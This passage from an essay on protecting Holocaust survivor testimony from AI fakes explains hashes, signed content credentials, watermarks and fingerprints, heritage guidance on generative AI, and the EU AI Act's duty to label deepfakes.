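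Starling Lab's claim that the archive is now "permanently" preserved is harder to accept, because storage agreements on Filecoin run for fixed periods and somebody has to keep renewing them. Wide copying also makes it harder to honour a survivor's later wish to withdraw. Registering only the hash avoids that problem, because nobody can reconstruct an interview from its hash.

It is less clear what the foundation now does to help outsiders verify a clip. It has worried about the problem since at least Stephen Smith's time as director, when USC Shoah Foundation's *Deepfakes and Holocaust Testimony* announced a panel on the danger that manipulated videos would delegitimise real testimonies. The 2025 annual report divides the life of a testimony into capture, post-production, access and preservation, and mentions talks with the British government about AI's threat to Holocaust history. According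 to the UNESCO Chair in AI and Human Rights, the foundation's chief technology officer, Sam Gustman, was due to give a talk in Paris in June 2026 called "Collect, Catalog, Preserve, Access, Verify". The last word suggests that verification has become a separate task, but a title is weak evidence of a working service, and a journalist with a suspicious clip probably still has to write to the staff.

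### What a signature adds

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, while a content credential also identifies who vouches for it. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). An archive that used it for Rosa's interview would go through these steps:

1. Its software writes a record of who digitised the tape, when, with what equipment and from which source.
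2. The software adds a hash of the video to the record.
3. The archive signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only it holds.
4. A viewer's program uses the matching public key to check the signature, then hashes the video again to check that it is the same one.

If someone changes the video or the record, the check fails. Each edited version can carry a new record that points to the one before it. A pupil could trace an English clip with a cloned voice back to the subtitled version, then to the digitised Polish tape.

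A valid signature does not make the content true. If a museum signed a video in which a generated Rosa says she called her brother's name, the signature would prove only that the museum had issued the video. As the World Privacy Forum points out, C2PA is not meant to determine directly whether content is trustworthy, and the absence of C2PA data can count against a file.

Nearly all existing interviews with survivors predate cameras that can digitally sign recordings. An archive can sign a 1985 tape today, but it would be vouching for its own records from 1985. People filming a current war often have phones that don't sign videos, and some remove identifying data so that soldiers can't find them. If viewers come to expect every genuine recording to carry a credential, these witnesses will be the easiest to dismiss.

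Platforms and editing programs also often remove the credentials attached to a file. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, compares signed provenance with two other methods that can still work when this happens. An imperceptible watermark is a hidden signal in the picture or sound. A soft hash, also called a fingerprint, gives similar values for files that look or sound similar, so it can recognise a compressed copy that an ordinary hash would miss.

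| Method | What an archive could use it for | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | Confirming that a stored file has not changed | Who made the file; whether a compressed copy is faithful |
| Signed credential | Showing who vouches for a file and which edits they recorded | Whether the signer is honest; where an unsigned file came from |
| Watermark | Recognising a marked file after someone has copied it | Anything that came from a tool without the watermark |
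| Soft hash | Finding copies of known footage online | Whether a similar file is a faithful copy or an altered one |

The soft hash may be the most immediately useful of these for a memorial with a large existing collection, because it needs no cooperation from whoever posts the copy. It could find Rosa's footage with a false caption or an altered soundtrack, but not a new video that shows her AI-generated face somewhere she was never filmed.

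For most archives, signed credentials are still only a recommendation. In January 2025, guidance from the U.S. Department of Defense promoted them for images, video, audio and text but called the field "nascent and rapidly evolving". *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, April 2026) is a call to action for libraries, archives and museums. Their group wants institutions to develop shared examples and tell C2PA what digital preservation needs, which suggests that its standard doesn't yet fully suit archives.

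### Advice on what to generate

Jana Keck, whose view is that heritage institutions shouldn't currently use generative AI to imagine what nobody can see, also has advice for institutions that do it anyway. In the March 2026 collection edited by Lee and colleagues, she recommends three rules:

1. Don't use diffusion models such as Midjourney to make pictures of the Holocaust. (Diffusion models build an image by gradually removing random noise.)
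2. Don't use generative tools for people, or for stages of a person's life, that left no historical record, unless you clearly mark the result as speculative.
3. Always label AI-generated content clearly, and document the models, methods, data and outside partners.

Keck adds that "with the help of AI" is not an adequate label. She is right, because the phrase could mean that a program removed scratches from a film or that it generated the whole scene.

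The first rule would exclude even the Israeli exhibition that used Midjourney to make pictures from survivors' own descriptions, although the survivors took part and could reject the results. It will also probably become outdated, because some newer image generators don't use diffusion, and a photorealistic fake is just as misleading if another kind of model made it. The second rule will last longer because it depends on the evidence about the person. It would require a warning on any words that a museum generated for Rosa's brother Emil. It is less clear how the rule applies to Rosa, who left a long record that doesn't answer the pupil's question about a goodbye.

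The Library of Congress has a planning framework for the decisions that come before any label. Abigail Potter, who works on it, explains in the same collection that an institution should first understand the need, the risks and its own data, then experiment, and only then put a system into use. The library has tried this on cataloguing and on creating metadata and summaries, with mixed results, and it won't introduce any of these uses without further tests.

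The framework fits talking survivors well, although it was not made for them. In the first phase, a museum would ask what visitors want that its recordings lack, and whether a separate narrator could supply it. Staff would also check whether her transcript was accurate and whether the English translation still identified who took Emil away. In the second phase, people who know her testimony would compare trial replies with the tape. The museum could stop after either phase without having shown anything to a pupil.

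Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden notes in her essay for Lee and colleagues that the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's revised 2026 recommendations for teachers make digital literacy a core competency in Holocaust education. She wants teachers to go beyond lists of appropriate and inappropriate uses and help pupils understand how the models work. This is one of the few safeguards that could help a pupil who encounters a fake at home. However, a history teacher with two or three lessons on the Holocaust would have to spend some of that time on machine learning.

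A recommendation specifically about testimony is still being prepared. The American University of Paris hosted a symposium on the subject from 22 to 24 June 2026. The call for papers, *CFP*, from the UNESCO Chair on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, listed voice cloning and deepfakes among the threats to testimonies online. The organisers asked how archives could serve researchers while respecting people "unable to provide or deny consent", and how to balance an archive's integrity against the protection of the people in it.

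The organisers were scheduled to present a draft on the Monday, and working groups were still due to be writing on the Wednesday morning. Philipp Ambach of the International Criminal Court was to chair the discussion of the draft's definitions, objectives and values, according to the American University of Paris. No final version appears to have been published, so no archive can yet claim to follow it. Even a finished text would be advice from a university chair and its guests, and would have less authority than the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics that inspired the project, which UNESCO's member states adopted.

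### The European duty to label deepfakes

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose when they have made a deepfake. The law defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The disclosure must be clear and made by the time someone first sees or hears the content. Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more.

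A separate duty requires makers of AI generators to put machine-readable marks in their output. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to add these hidden marks, but not more time to meet the visible disclosure requirement.

There are several exceptions:

- Authorities don't have to disclose deepfakes that the law allows them to use against crime.
- The makers of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.
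- People who use AI for private, non-professional purposes have no duty to disclose.
- Text has a narrower rule, which covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

A museum in Berlin that showed an AI-generated Rosa would have to label her as such. It could hardly claim the exception for fiction while presenting her as a source of history. It would also have to label a real passage of her testimony played in a cloned English voice, because the sound is artificial even though the memory is hers. A recorded clip is not a deepfake if software only selects it. Whether the SPD broke the rule with its Jeanette Wolff video depends on when the party published it and what it told viewers.

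The definition is unclear about depictions of the dead. A woman whom the Nazis murdered in 1944 may not count as an "existing" person, although a video of her at Auschwitz would resemble a real place and real events. A court would probably prefer the reading that protects viewers.

A museum could satisfy the law with one clear notice at the start of a visit. It would not have to mark which of Rosa's sentences came from her tape and which came from the model, though that is the information a pupil needs.

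Experts in Germany had reached a similar view six weeks before the duty began. The House of the Wannsee Conference, the memorial in the villa where the 1942 meeting took place, held a conference on AI and history on 17 and 18 June 2026. One panel included Iris Groschek of the Hamburg memorials, the computer scientist Vera Schmitt and the lawyer Lisa Käde. The Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Is AI Writing History?* (2026) reports that the panellists concluded that labelling requirements alone are insufficient, and called for institutions across Europe to develop shared guidelines, legal frameworks and clear boundaries for the use of AI.

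This was a panel's judgement, not a research finding, but Possin's figures on Facebook's labels and Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with warnings both support it. Another speaker, Felix Stalder of the Zurich University of the Arts, compared social media to an engine and AI to its fuel. If he is right, labelling AI content addresses the less important part of the problem.

### Outside the archives

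An archive's rules for its own exhibits don't bind anyone else. SchoolAI could offer an Anne Frank chatbot that avoided blaming the Nazis without agreeing to any archive's promise about recorded answers. The strangers who invented a childhood for Peter Kraus needed only his name, not his testimony, his photograph or a trained model of him.

Copyright helps archives act against some fakes. If someone posts an altered copy of a Shoah Foundation interview, the foundation, which owns the footage, can ask the platform to remove it. It has a much weaker claim against a wholly generated video that copies none of its footage, and the laws on dead people's likenesses seldom protect an ordinary survivor. As generators improve, fakes need less original footage, so this safeguard will probably weaken.

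The EU AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes can reach people whom an archive cannot. It applies to professional users outside the EU if people use their output inside it, which presumably includes someone in Pakistan who earns advertising money from an account. But a regulator has to identify the person behind the account before it can fine them. The duty also falls on the person who makes the deepfake, not on the platform that spreads it. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that the largest platforms may need to take, which is closer to what the German memorials demanded in their open letter.

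The Shoah Foundation can work with a university laboratory on hashes and has lawyers to enforce its terms. A local museum with forty tapes may have no such partner or lawyers, and a family with a grandmother's story on cassette has neither. Hashing forty files takes an afternoon and free software, so a larger archive could help smaller ones a great deal by keeping a registry of their hashes.

Memorials have a precedent for influencing systems they don't own. Ehrenreich and Haley Goldman recall that around 2000, a search for "Did the Holocaust really happen?" tended to return deniers' websites, because neither the search companies nor the museums had planned for such a question. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum expanded its online articles and worked with Google to make them more prominent. Ehrenreich and Haley Goldman now propose partnerships with the companies that build language models,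 along with trials in classrooms around the world. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a search engine could send people to the museum's page, whereas a chatbot writes its own answer, and the museum can't see most of those answers.

| Failure | In force | Only recommended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | Recorded-answers-only rules at particular museums; EU duty to disclose deepfakes | Keck's rules; a source link for every reply | Companies' chatbots; EU law doesn't require a museum to separate real sentences from invented ones |
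| Missing consent | US Holocaust Memorial Museum's ban on AI training without its written consent | The Paris draft, still unfinished | The museum's consent is not the survivor's; outsiders may ask nobody |
| Copied likeness | Shoah Foundation's limits on copying; Fortunoff's controlled access | Universities' shared practice on AI companies' requests | Anyone can clone a voice from a public clip; a generated face may copy no footage |
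| Genuine footage called fake | Registered hashes for over 55,000 Shoah Foundation testimonies | Signed credentials; digital literacy in schools | Compressed clips, small collections and phone footage from current wars |
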